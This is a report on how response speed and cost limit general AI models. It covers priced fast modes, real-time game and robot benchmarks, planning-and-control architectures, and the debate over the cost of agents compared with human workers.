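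Ordinary progress in chips has increased speed only modestly. Erdil estimates that each new generation of Nvidia chips from the V100 to the H100 raised the speed available at a given price by about 25 percent. Cerebras, a chip company, places the memory right beside the arithmetic units on one very large chip, which greatly raises the bandwidth. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports up to 750 tokens a second for the model GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware, up to 14 times the standard speed. But this kind of memory takes up a lot of silicon, so a large model needs many of these expensive chips. OpenAI at first offered the mode only to selected customers and said it would expand access as capacity grew.

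At 750 tokens a second, the 2,000 reasoning tokens in the earlier example would take 2.7 seconds instead of 25. A 100-millisecond deadline would allow 75 tokens, which is enough for a short command but not for much reasoning.

The simplest way for a model to answer sooner is to generate fewer tokens. Cutting the reasoning from 2,000 tokens to 200 means generating it takes a tenth of the time on any hardware, and it is cheaper. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra got better results than earlier models in several evaluations with substantially fewer output tokens. Anthropic lets users of its Claude models choose an effort level, and suggests combining a low level with faster generation for straightforward tasks. On harder tasks, a shorter answer may be worse. Epoch AI compared models from the major providers and found that, among those with the best combinations of speed and accuracy, halving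 the error rate typically meant taking two to six times as long.

### What fast service costs

Developers now sell the same model at several speeds. The table shows the price per million tokens of GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI's late 2026 price list, *Flagship models*.

| Service | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Background, within 8 hours | $4.80 | $24 |
| Background, within 2 hours | $5.60 | $28 |
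| Standard | $8 | $40 |
| Fast | $16 | $80 |
| Ultrafast, to the end of February 2027 | $24 | $120 |
| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | $48 | $240 |

The fastest service costs five times as much as the slowest, and from March it will cost ten times as much. When a customer can wait, the operator can fill batches and run the work when the hardware is less busy. The eight-hour service is good enough for the overnight research summary, but even Ultrafast is too slow for the car if the model has to reason first.

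Anthropic offers a fast mode that runs the same model up to 2.5 times as fast. For Claude Fable 5.2, it costs $16 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens. Anthropic recommends fast mode for interactive work such as live debugging, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks. When it introduced fast mode with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, it charged up to six times the standard rate, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported. Fast mode cost $150 per million output tokens on Opus 4.6 and $50 on Opus 4.8, and it costs $40 on Opus 5.5.

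The companies reveal little about how they achieve these speeds. The software engineer Sean Goedecke infers that Anthropic runs smaller batches, which would fit both the moderate speed-up and the high initial price. A faster service may also use a different model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes a model that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. Some of that speed comes from its size, since it is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex. Goedecke found the smaller model noticeably less capable and more likely to make mistakes when using tools.

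An advertised speed also differs from a guaranteed one. In *Fast mode for API Customers*, OpenAI promises large customers more than 80 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol, but measures this by the median request in each five-minute period, so nearly half the requests could be slower without breaking the promise. OpenAI gives no speed guarantee for GPT-6 Astra in Fast mode.

### Work that can run side by side

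Faster generation shortens every answer, whereas more copies of a model help only if there is work to divide among them. With *n* copies, the time for a job is roughly

time = serial part + parallel part ÷ *n*

and it stops falling once every separate piece of work has its own copy. Suppose the research assistant needs three minutes for each of its forty papers and another five to combine the results. One copy takes 125 minutes and forty copies take eight. Four thousand copies would also take eight, unless they could usefully split up a single paper, because the combining can't begin until the papers have been read.

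Large projects can contain a lot of parallel work. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, so a single agent working at the same speed would have needed about a hundred years if none of the effort was duplicated. Mathematics suits parallel work because agents can try many approaches at once and share whatever works.

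A single decision contains much less work that can be divided among copies of a model, so running 10,000 copies of a slow braking system would not make it brake sooner. Extra copies can sometimes improve a decision without delaying it much, for example by working on it independently and taking a majority vote. They can also examine different options at the same time, but each copy still needs time to finish its own chain of reasoning.

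Some long projects are mostly serial too. A researcher who has to see the result of one experiment before designing the next gains little from extra assistants. In its announcement of Ultrafast mode, OpenAI describes staff who used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results the next morning. It expects the faster model to let them go through several rounds in a working day. The number of rounds also depends on how long the experiments take to run.

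## How general models perform when the world does not wait

In most tests of AI agents, the environment does not change while the model thinks. A spreadsheet stays the same until the agent clicks on it, and researchers often pause video games and robot simulators between actions. These scores measure how well the model chooses actions, but not whether it chooses them fast enough. In 2026, several research groups measured the effect of the pauses by running the same tasks with and without them.

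### The same games at different speeds

*GYM-ANYTHING-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) presents 100 small computer games that can't be won without timely reactions. The model sees screenshots and acts through a mouse and keyboard. In one game, it has to enter a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving, so a key may have moved by the time the click arrives. Each game can run at normal speed, run more slowly, or freeze until the model acts. Each also comes with a solver program that reads the game's internal state and wins using the same mouse and keyboard actions, which proves the game can be won.

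The table shows the share of the games that GPT-6 Astra passed at the highest difficulty.

| Speed of the game | Low reasoning effort | Very high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8% | 9% |
| 64 times slower | 42% | 57% |
| Paused | 58% | 75% |

With very high effort, the pass rate was 17 percent at a quarter of normal speed and 48 percent at a sixteenth.

More reasoning helped Astra much less when the games kept running while it reasoned. With the games paused, it passed 17 more of them at very high effort than at low effort. At normal speed, it passed only one more, while the average attempt took 7.2 minutes instead of 4.3 and cost $4.50 instead of $2.76.

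These agents often take more than ten seconds per action. When a game runs 64 times slower, ten seconds of thinking take only 0.16 seconds of game time, which is close to a human reaction time. A model with Astra's skill and 64 times its speed should therefore pass more than half of the games, which would be roughly human performance. One of the researchers, who had not seen the games before, passed 9 out of 20 at normal speed, in 2.2 minutes on average. Because this was one person playing 20 games, the true human rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds, but even a quarter is far above 9 percent.

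To check whether the games were hard for reasons other than speed, Aggarwal and Welleck made a second version of each, with the same goal and controls but no need to act in real time. Astra passed 66 percent of these. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 57 percent, compared with 5 percent of the real-time versions. Weaker models had problems besides speed. Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, passed 1 percent of the real-time games and 2 percent of the others. GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper OpenAI model, passed 6 percent across all difficulty levels at normal speed and 29.8 percent with the games paused, so it would have failed most games even if it had answered instantly.

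### Rankings change when the clock runs

A fast model can beat a more capable slow one. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The World Won't Wait* with RealtimeBench, which has 180 tasks in six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. The models read a text description of the game and choose from the legal actions. While a model is deciding, its previous action stays in effect. The score, from 0 to 100, measures progress towards a target, such as flying through 25 gaps between pipes.

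GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, took about 19 seconds per response, while its main competitor, Jev, took about half a second. Jev is a decision model, which reads a situation and a list of options and gives each option a probability in a single forward pass, without writing any text. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six game types when the games were paused, but when they were running it averaged 1.51 points to Jev's 13.51. GPT-6.1-sol also cost about 46 times as much per task.

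A delay of less than a second can make a safe move fatal. In one Snake game, turning left was safe when the model received the state of the board. The model took 824 milliseconds to respond, but the snake moved every 667 milliseconds, so it had already gone further down when it turned, and it ran into a deadly decoy.

The table shows how some of the models scored with the games running.

| Model | Type | Average response time | Score |
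|---|---|---|---|
| StartLux 27B | Decision | 0.82 s | 16.62 |
| Clef 27B | Decision | 0.65 s | 16.34 |
| Jev | Decision | 0.52 s | 13.51 |
| JevK5 4B | Decision | 0.25 s | 7.42 |
| Open-Jev-2B | Decision | 0.41 s | 1.65 |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | Language | 1.60 s | 5.95 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | Language | 7.72 s | 2.44 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | Language | 18.97 s | 1.51 |

No model scored above 17 points out of 100. Every model that scored above 6 responded in less than a second, but speed alone did not ensure a high score. Open-Jev-2B was faster than Jev but scored barely higher than GPT-6.1-sol.

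Games between models show a similar reversal. In *Beyond Scaling*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models play a two-player war game against each other, both in turns with unlimited thinking time and in real time. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a reasoning model, won all its turn-based matches and came first of 14 models. In real time it won 21 percent and came 17th of 18. The two leagues had different members, so these ranks are not strictly comparable. Two versions of the same Qwen3 model allow a cleaner comparison. The version that reasons at length won 50 percent of its turn-based matches and 42 percent of its real-time matches, while the version that answers directly won 23 percent and 73 percent. In another analysis, the direct version made 492 moves per game and the reasoning version 95.

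The best real-time player, GLM-4.6, came fourth in the turn-based league. Li and colleagues partly attribute its real-time success to the well-optimised servers it ran on. A real-time ranking therefore depends on the servers as well as the model, and it can change when the provider upgrades them or when they get busy.

Slow decisions can also cause harm that a pass rate does not measure. *RT-Safe* (2026) tested agents that move around a simulated environment among other moving actors. They completed 91.3 percent of tasks when the world paused for their decisions and 94.1 percent when it did not, but the share of tasks they finished without a safety incident fell from 19.8 to 0.7 percent. About 84 percent of the real-time collisions happened while the agent was waiting for the model. The agents adapted somewhat, making fewer four-metre moves and more of one or two metres. The model with the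 fewest collisions in the paused world was not the best one in real time.

Robot benchmarks differ in how much they show about delay. Dong and colleagues cite Embodied First Exam, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 23 of 54 tasks with moving objects or changing scenes when the world paused and 17 when it kept going, a much smaller loss than in the fast computer games. On RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark, the ten best entries on 1 December 2026 all used general-purpose agents. The leader succeeded 87.5 percent of the time, twice as often as the best robot-control network. However, the RoboDojo simulator stops while the model thinks. In one evaluation, tasks with 8 to 76 seconds of robot motion took an average of 55 minutes of computation. The organisers also found that some of the top agents had received solution guides and fixed target coordinates in their prompts. The leaderboard is therefore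 weak evidence that a general-purpose agent could do the same work at a useful speed.

### Late decisions and bad decisions

An agent that does worse in real time may be deciding too late, or it may simply be deciding badly. Faster hardware helps with the first problem and better training with the second. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained a small neural network to imitate a script that plays the shooting game Doom, and compared how often three players hit their target in real time:

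- The script, with no added delay, hit with 95.5 percent of its shots.
- The same script hit with 86.8 percent when it had to wait for the network's reply before every decision, although it ignored what the reply said.
- The network hit with 80.0 percent.

Waiting accounts for the 8.7-point gap between the two versions of the script. The network's worse decisions account for the further 6.8 points. On a second computer, which kept better time, waiting had no measurable effect, but worse decisions still led to a loss of 5.6 points. Shin and colleagues then retrained the network on situations from its own games, using the script's choices as the correct answers. Retraining recovered 4.1 and 2.6 points in two evaluations on the first computer.

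The network's hit rate was 83.8 percent in live play, compared with 98.6 percent when estimated by a common shortcut, which is to test with the game paused and estimate the effect of delay from the average response time. The network typically took 2 milliseconds to decide and the game moves on every 28.6 milliseconds, so a calculation in whole game steps predicts almost no loss.

Shin and colleagues also simulated a conveyor belt on which each part reaches a sorting gate 400 milliseconds after the camera sees it. If no decision has arrived by then, the part passes, even if it is defective. Delays of up to 380 milliseconds did not worsen the script's performance. At 400 milliseconds or more, the script and the network did equally badly, because their decisions came too late to affect any part.

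Occasional slow replies made the network miss the deadline earlier than its average speed would suggest. With four simulations on one computer, half of its replies took less than 3.7 milliseconds, but one in a hundred took more than 66.7 milliseconds. When the researchers added a delay of 340 to 370 milliseconds, between 6 and 13 percent of the decisions came too late. With one simulation at a time, fewer than 1 percent did. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that includes simulated driving and drone flight, advances the environment by each model's median response time, so it leaves out the slow replies that are most likely to cause a crash.

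### Planning slowly and acting fast

Engineers do not have to wait for a general model that is fast enough to control everything itself. They can give it the decisions that change slowly and leave the rest to something quicker. A typical arrangement for a robot works like this:

1. The general model looks at the scene and sets a goal, such as grasping the handle of a mug.
2. A fast controller reads the robot's sensors many times a second and moves the arm towards the handle.
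3. The general model works out the next goal while the controller continues with the current one.
4. When the new goal arrives, the controller switches to it.

Shin and colleagues mention a system that pairs a reasoning model, which takes about 1.5 seconds per response, with a control loop that runs 15 times a second, so the loop runs about 22 times for each response.

General models and robot-control networks tend to be good at different things. In a RoboDojo evaluation cited by Dong and colleagues, the general model GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 4 percent of precision tasks, compared with 16.75 percent for the robot-control network DM0.5. On open-ended tasks, which need more reasoning, Astra succeeded on 31 percent and DM0.5 on 2 percent. When the two are combined, the general model doesn't have to supervise every movement. In one RoboDojo experiment, having the general model review every fourth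 controller action instead of every one cut its token use from 7.66 million to 2.80 million and raised the success rate.

The arrangement fails when the goal goes out of date before the general model notices, for instance because somebody has taken the mug away, or when the controller has never learned the movement the goal requires. A controller also cannot work unsupervised for long if its errors build up. In *System1-Arena*, nine models chose the right action in 67 to 71 percent of single steps, but their success rates on complete tasks ranged from 5.7 to 32.9 percent. Jev succeeded on 17.4 percent of complete tasks, and the four smallest decision models on at most 3.1 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that one wrong action can put the model in a situation that makes all its later decisions worse.

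Many robot-control networks reduce the number of decisions by producing a chunk of several movements at a time. If a network produces 50 commands at once and the robot carries out 50 a second, each chunk lasts one second. The robot stands still between chunks if the network waits for it to finish one before starting on the next. If the network starts early, the new chunk may not fit the old one. For example, the old chunk may be taking the arm round the left of a bottle when the new one, based on a later image, goes round the right, and switching halfway could knock the bottle over.

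Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) developed a method called real-time chunking to prevent this:

1. The network begins to compute a new chunk while the robot is still carrying out the old one.
2. The software estimates how many old commands the robot will carry out before the new chunk is ready, and fixes them as the beginning of the new chunk.
3. The network fills in the remaining commands so that they continue smoothly from the fixed ones.
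4. When the computation ends, the robot carries on with the new chunk without stopping.

Dong and colleagues give about 0.2 seconds as the decision time of a recent type of robot-control network, during which the robot in the example would carry out ten old commands. If a hand enters the scene just after the camera has taken an image, the robot has to finish the current chunk before it can start one based on a new image, so it may take up to 0.4 seconds to react. With a general model that needs 20 seconds, it could take 40, and a chunk would have to contain at least 1,000 commands. Chunking can keep the robot moving during a short delay, but it doesn't let a slow model respond to surprises. According to Dong and colleagues, researchers have yet to test agents in which a general-purpose model deliberates while the robot is moving.

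### Thinking between attempts

If a task comes up repeatedly, a slow model can do its thinking between one attempt and the next. Pan, Li and colleagues developed such a method, called TORSI, in which GPT-6.1-sol teaches Jev to play the games in RealtimeBench. It works separately for each type of game:

1. Jev plays ten practice tasks with the clock running, and the software records what it did and when each action took effect.
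2. GPT-6.1-sol studies the failures. It returns to saved moments in the games and tries other actions with the clock paused or slowed.
3. It drafts written instructions, which Jev tries out at normal speed. GPT-6.1-sol then revises them.
4. Jev plays ten further tasks with the finished instructions. They replace the old ones only if its average score rises.
5. The cycle starts again with Jev's remaining mistakes.

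One lesson for Mario was to release the jump button before trying to jump again. Jev reads the instructions during play and never has to wait for GPT-6.1-sol.

After two rounds, Jev's average on a separate set of test tasks rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six types of game. The teaching cost about $24 in model fees. Most of the gain depended on practice. In a one-round comparison, Jev averaged 13.08 with instructions that GPT-6.1-sol wrote from the failures alone, 14.14 when only GPT-6.1-sol practiced, 13.07 when only Jev practiced, and 19.35 when both did. The amount of practice differed between these versions, so the comparison does not show exactly how much each part contributes.

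Each game has ten tasks, so the individual scores are also noisy. In Temple, a game of dodging obstacles, the first round of instructions raised Jev's score from 4 to 47 on the tasks used to accept or reject them, but only from 11 to 25 on the test tasks. The overall improvement is more convincing because it appears in every game and partly carries over to other models. The same instructions raised StartLux 4B's score from 12.22 to 25.05. StartLux 27B's average score rose from 16.62 to 20.43, but it got worse at Tetris and Temple.

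TORSI needs an environment that can be returned to an earlier state. The teacher can repeatedly restart a game from the moment before a collision, but a real robot cannot undo dropping a glass. Pan, Li and colleagues did not test the instructions on unfamiliar types of game. The models also received the state of the game as text, so the results exclude the time and errors involved in interpreting images.

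### Turning skill into a program

A general model that can write code has another way to work around its slowness. Aggarwal and Welleck repeated their test with GPT-6 Astra allowed to run programs that could request screenshots and use the mouse and keyboard. At very high effort, its pass rate rose from 9 to 31 percent on the real-time games, but only from 66 to 74 percent on the versions that did not require real-time action.

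Code helped because Astra's scripts could monitor the screen and act between Astra's responses. In the game with the moving keyboard, a script found the keys by comparing the screen with stored images of them and clicked on them within 200 milliseconds. In a safe-opening game, a script tracked markers on turning gears and estimated when to release a clutch. Astra still needed many seconds to work out what a script should do, but the script then ran without Astra.

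How much scripts help depends on the model writing them. At low effort, Astra's pass rate rose only from 8 to 14 percent, and GPT-6 Luna's from 1 to 5 percent. Even a 31 percent pass rate is far below the 75 percent that Astra reached without code when the games paused. Aggarwal and Welleck found that scripts were hard to write when the model could not reliably get the necessary information from the image or could not prepare in advance.

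A developer can also have the program written before the job begins. Zheng, Ren and He (2026), in *Program Distillation*, used 27 standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and making a simulated figure walk. The method resembles distillation, except that the large model's skill goes into ordinary code instead of a smaller network:

1. The large model receives a description of the task, a list of the available measurements and a simple program that already runs.
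2. It rewrites the program and tries it in a simulator.
3. The software keeps the new version if it scores better on a fixed set of practice runs.
4. After a limited number of versions, the software freezes the best one and tests it on new runs.

A program of this kind can outperform the model that wrote it, despite being less capable, because it loses less to delay. Suppose a large model would score 90 with unlimited time but loses 70 points by responding too late, leaving it with 20. A program that would score only 60 but loses 1 point to delay ends up with 59.

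On a scale from 0 to 1, the initial programs averaged 0.204 and the best set of finished programs, which Claude Opus 5 wrote, averaged 0.728. Networks trained with PPO, a standard RL method, averaged 0.656. Two decision models that had no training on the tasks scored 0.239 and 0.192. Claude Opus 5's programs completed all the tests in 96 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor, while the faster of the two decision models took more than nine hours on a graphics chip. Writing Claude's programs took 23 hours, while training the PPO networks took about five hours.

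Most of the advantage over PPO came from tasks with a short list of possible actions, where the programs scored 0.864 and PPO scored 0.733. On tasks that require continuous adjustments, such as walking, the programs scored 0.633 and PPO scored 0.603. The tasks also lacked much of the difficulty of real environments, because each program controlled one known system and received exact measurements, such as the angle of the pole, instead of finding the pole in a camera image.

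### Events nobody prepared for

All these arrangements do the slow computation in advance, so they work best when events go as expected. Suppose a pipe bursts above a warehouse robot. The robot's goal is to fetch a box, its instructions cover how to pass people and shelves, and its program has no measurement for water on the floor. The general model might well identify the danger, but the robot will keep moving until something makes it stop and query the model.

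Dong and colleagues describe a design for such cases. A small, fast detector on the robot calls the slow model when the scene looks unusual. While the model runs, the controller keeps the robot on paths from which it can still reach a safe state. In a 2024 test of this approach, GPT-4 took an average of 18.88 seconds to assess an unusual scene when it reasoned step by step. A car at 100 kilometres an hour would travel more than 500 metres in that time, though newer models may be faster. A drone with room to hover can wait much more easily.

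The detector can also miss a danger that looks ordinary, such as a box of the usual shape and colour that is far too heavy for the shelf. Stopping is not always safe either. *RT-Safe* recorded an average of 34 contacts per episode while the agents were thinking and the other actors kept moving. A robot that freezes in a busy corridor can become an obstacle. Dong and colleagues note that designers rarely specify what a robot should do while its model reasons, such as hold its position, continue the last command or retreat.

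For rare emergencies, a real-time system still needs a fast component that responds acceptably without interpreting the situation. One example is a rule to brake for any large object in the road. This rule covers many events that nobody listed in advance, but unlike a general model, it cannot tell a rock from an empty plastic bag.

### How much work cannot wait

Most agents in commercial use do not face these problems. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 development teams between April and November 2025. Among the agents in use or on trial, 66 percent could take minutes or longer to respond and 17 percent had no set limit, based on 53 answers.

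According to the interviews, such long delays are acceptable because many of the agents do background work that would otherwise take staff hours or days, such as preparing requests for insurance approval or investigating software faults. Several teams said that an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times as fast as giving the task to a colleague. Fifteen of the 20 systems could work without anyone waiting for an immediate answer, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches.

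The other five needed to respond in real time. They included voice agents, which have to keep up with human conversation. The teams building the voice agents named latency as their greatest challenge.

Fourteen of the 20 teams used existing models without further training. Of the four teams with an explicit limit on response time, three had trained a model further and the fourth relied on techniques such as storing answers for reuse. Four cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they fit the pattern in the experiments, where systems that have to be fast are often less general.

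A survey of working agents can easily understate how often models are too slow, because teams choose tasks that can wait. Suppose companies would like to automate 100 jobs, of which 60 can wait and 40 cannot. If they automate all 60 that can wait but give up on 35 of the others because the models are too slow, they end up with 65 working agents. A survey would show that 92 percent of those agents do jobs that can wait, although slowness ruled out more than a third of the original jobs.

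The survey by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues cannot show how large this effect is, since it covers neither abandoned projects nor jobs that nobody tried to automate. Its respondents also probably came disproportionately from the researchers' professional networks. Still, some of the tolerance for delay is genuine. Insurance paperwork was not urgent before agents could do it, and a faster model would not make it so. Jobs such as driving, nursing and answering the telephone often require an immediate response, and a general model may be able to take over the paperwork in these jobs years before the rest.

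## What a general model costs per task compared with a person

When a job can wait, the buyer's main concern is usually price. The cost ratio compares a model with the person it would replace:

cost ratio = cost of having the model do the task ÷ cost of having a person do it

Suppose an engineer who costs $120 an hour needs two hours to repair a program. If a model does it for $7.20, it costs 3 percent of the engineer's $240. The model's full cost includes failed attempts, the computers it uses for experiments and the time people spend checking its work. Published figures often cover only the tokens, which can make a model look cheaper than it is.

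### Measuring tasks in human hours

To calculate a cost ratio, researchers need to know how long a person takes over each task. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI agents, has collected such times for a large set of tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it uses them:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
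2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's time horizon.

A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

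The human times probably overstate how long an experienced employee would take, because the professionals were new to each task. If someone who knew the program could repair it in a third of the time, a cost ratio of 3 percent would become 9 percent. The times are also less reliable for long tasks. When METR enlarged the set in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable.

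### Reading a curve of success against spending

Up to a point, an agent can usually complete longer tasks if it is allowed to spend more on each one. To plot this, researchers set a spending limit, count every run that hasn't finished within it as a failure, and calculate the time horizon, then repeat the process with other limits. The table shows the resulting curve for an invented model.

| Spending limit per task | Time horizon | Limit ÷ horizon |
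|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 3 minutes | $2 per hour |
| $1 | 1 hour | $1 per hour |
| $10 | 2 hours | $5 per hour |
| $100 | 2.5 hours | $40 per hour |

The horizon is measured in hours of human work. Up to $1, the horizon grows faster than the budget. After that it grows more slowly, and raising the budget from $10 to $100 adds only half an hour. Human work has no such plateau, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task.

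Real models show the same flattening. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. In September 2026, it ran Claude Fable 5.1 at five levels of reasoning effort (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The highest level used 11 times as many output tokens as the lowest and raised the score from 58 to 66. The last step up in effort added one point and raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

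### The argument that leading agents are becoming uneconomic

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, published in December 2025, Toby Ord asked what an hour's worth of human work costs when an agent does it. METR's total bills could not answer this. METR lets a model keep spending until its results stop improving, and sometimes continues long after that. Ord instead used a METR chart that plots the time horizons of several models, and of human engineers, against spending. Both axes are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight diagonal line. His method was as follows:

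1. Take a diagonal line and move it towards lower costs until it only just touches a model's curve. The point of contact, which Ord calls the sweet spot, gives the model's cheapest hourly rate. In the invented example, this is about $1.
2. Follow the curve upwards until its slope is a tenth of the slope at the sweet spot. Here, 10 percent more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1 percent. Ord calls this the saturation point and accepts that the choice of a tenth is somewhat arbitrary.
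3. Compare the models to see whether longer horizons go with higher hourly costs.

The human engineers cost $120 an hour. At the task lengths where they cost least per hour, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They cost far more near the longest tasks they could handle, with Grok 4 rising to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it would fail half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour, or $525 for work that an engineer would do for $180.

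Models with longer time horizons tended to cost more per hour, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord concluded that growing spending had driven part of the rise in time horizons, and that this could not continue indefinitely. Practical use would then fall further behind what the best models can do. He compared the leading results to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible rather than what is practical.

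Ord pointed out several weaknesses in his own analysis. The chart covered few models, and METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of o1, an older and particularly expensive one, so their true costs could be several times lower. He also had not plotted hourly cost against release date or calculated the strength of the correlation. In February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he called his result "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

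### The reply from individual runs

A 2026 reply to Ord reaches the opposite conclusion, using METR's data on individual runs. It estimates each run's cost from its token count and divides this by the human cost of the same task. For each model, it then takes the median of this ratio across successful runs on tasks close to the model's time horizon. The median is about 3 percent for leading models and has not risen as time horizons have grown.

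The total cost per task has risen, but so has the amount of work in a task. If a model moves from one-hour tasks at $3.60 to ten-hour tasks at $36, the cost per task rises tenfold, but so does the cost of an engineer doing the work, so the model still costs 3 percent as much as the engineer. By this measure, a model becomes less competitive only if its costs rise faster than the human cost of the work.

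The reply also calculates how quickly horizons would have grown if buyers had refused to pay more than a fixed fraction of the human cost. For each task length, it multiplies two probabilities:

chance of an affordable success = chance of success × chance that a success is within the limit

The affordable horizon is the length of the longest tasks that a model completes within the cost limit at least 50 percent of the time. For example, if a model completes 60 percent of two-hour tasks and 90 percent of those successes are within the limit, it completes 54 percent of two-hour tasks within the limit. If it completes half of all three-hour tasks and 95 percent of those successes are within the limit, the share is 47.5 percent. Its ordinary horizon is then three hours, and its affordable horizon is a little less.

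With cost limits from a quarter down to a thirty-second of human cost, the affordable horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months since 2024, about the same rate as with no limit. If an engineer costs $120 an hour, the strictest limit is $3.75 per hour of human work. Some models exceed that limit, but enough stay within it to maintain the growth rate.

According to the reply, Ord's figures are too high because he divided a spending limit by a time horizon. The limit has to cover the most expensive tasks that affect the horizon, and these can be much longer than the horizon. Suppose a model does a 1.6-hour task for $2 and a four-hour task for $20, which works out to $1.25 and $5 an hour. If the model needs to succeed at some four-hour tasks to reach a measured horizon of 1.6 hours, the limit has to be $20. Dividing $20 by 1.6 gives $12.50 an hour, which is more than the actual hourly cost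 of either task.

GPT-5's median successful run on a task of one to two hours cost $1.29, but the model reached a time horizon in that range only with a spending limit above $10. Across models, dividing the spending limit by the time horizon gave a figure 9 to 64 times the median hourly cost. Because the size of this error varies so much between models, it can also create a trend where none exists.

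The 3 percent figure has its own selection problem because it counts only successes. Suppose a company has ten two-hour tasks. A model completes the five easiest for $5 each and fails the others, which would have cost $300 each to complete. The median success costs about 2 percent of the engineer's $240, but that figure leaves out the five failed tasks. METR's data suggest that tasks do differ this much. On tasks about as long as GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on roughly a third and failed every time on another third.

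The reply partly tests for this. Counting failed runs raised the ratio for several OpenAI reasoning models, which are expensive to run even when they fail, but made little difference for most others. Ratios also stayed below 100 percent on tasks short enough for each model to complete 80 percent of them. If selection is about equally strong for every model, it affects the trend less than the level. The reply is therefore convincing evidence that the tasks models can do are cheap, but it gives less reason to expect that the tasks they fail would become affordable if a company spent more on running them.

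### Which cost to measure

Ord and the reply divide different costs by different amounts of work, so they disagree partly about what to measure. In July 2026, METR published an overview of measures that take cost into account. The table lists the main measures and the question each can be used to answer.

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Score at a fixed budget | Which model does best for, say, $10? |
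| Score at the plateau | How well does a model do when more money hardly helps? |
| Cost of a fixed score | What is the least a buyer has to pay for this result? |
| Human-relative cost | How does that price compare with a person's? |
| Expenditure horizon | Up to what budget does an agent achieve at least as much as a person would for the same money? |
| Expenditure saving | How much can a buyer save by using the agent first and switching to a person when that becomes better value? |

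METR's time horizons are close to plateau scores, so they tell us little about price. The expenditure horizon is useful for work that a person or an agent can keep improving, such as making a program faster. METR (2026) tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two regular contributors said that each 1 percent improvement took about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then asked six agents to improve on a record from March 2026.

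The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements and were good value for the first few thousand dollars, after which a person would have achieved more for the same money. METR's estimate of the human cost is rough, since it relies mainly on two interviews and a language model's judgement of past contributions.

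In most runs, experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost, so a calculation based on tokens would have missed most of it. METR thinks a better set-up would waste less computing time, but doubts that this would change the expenditure horizons much.

### Falling and rising prices

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measures the cost of a fixed score over time and the cost of the best score available. It combines token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks. The table shows how quickly the price of a given score fell among models that offered the best value.

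| Benchmark | Price falls each year by a factor of | 90 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 |

A factor below 1 would mean a rising price, so the software data, which come from only 13 price points, are compatible with no fall in price. Over the same period, the cost of running the best model on each benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute this increase to larger models and longer reasoning, which RL training encourages.

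The price of a given capability falls over time, even though each new capability that sets a record costs more than the last. In this invented example, the price of an old capability falls by a factor of five a year, and each new record costs five times as much as the previous one.

| Capability | Price in year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record in year 0 | $1 | $0.20 | $0.04 |
| Record in year 1 | Not available | $5 | $1 |
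| Record in year 2 | Not available | Not available | $25 |

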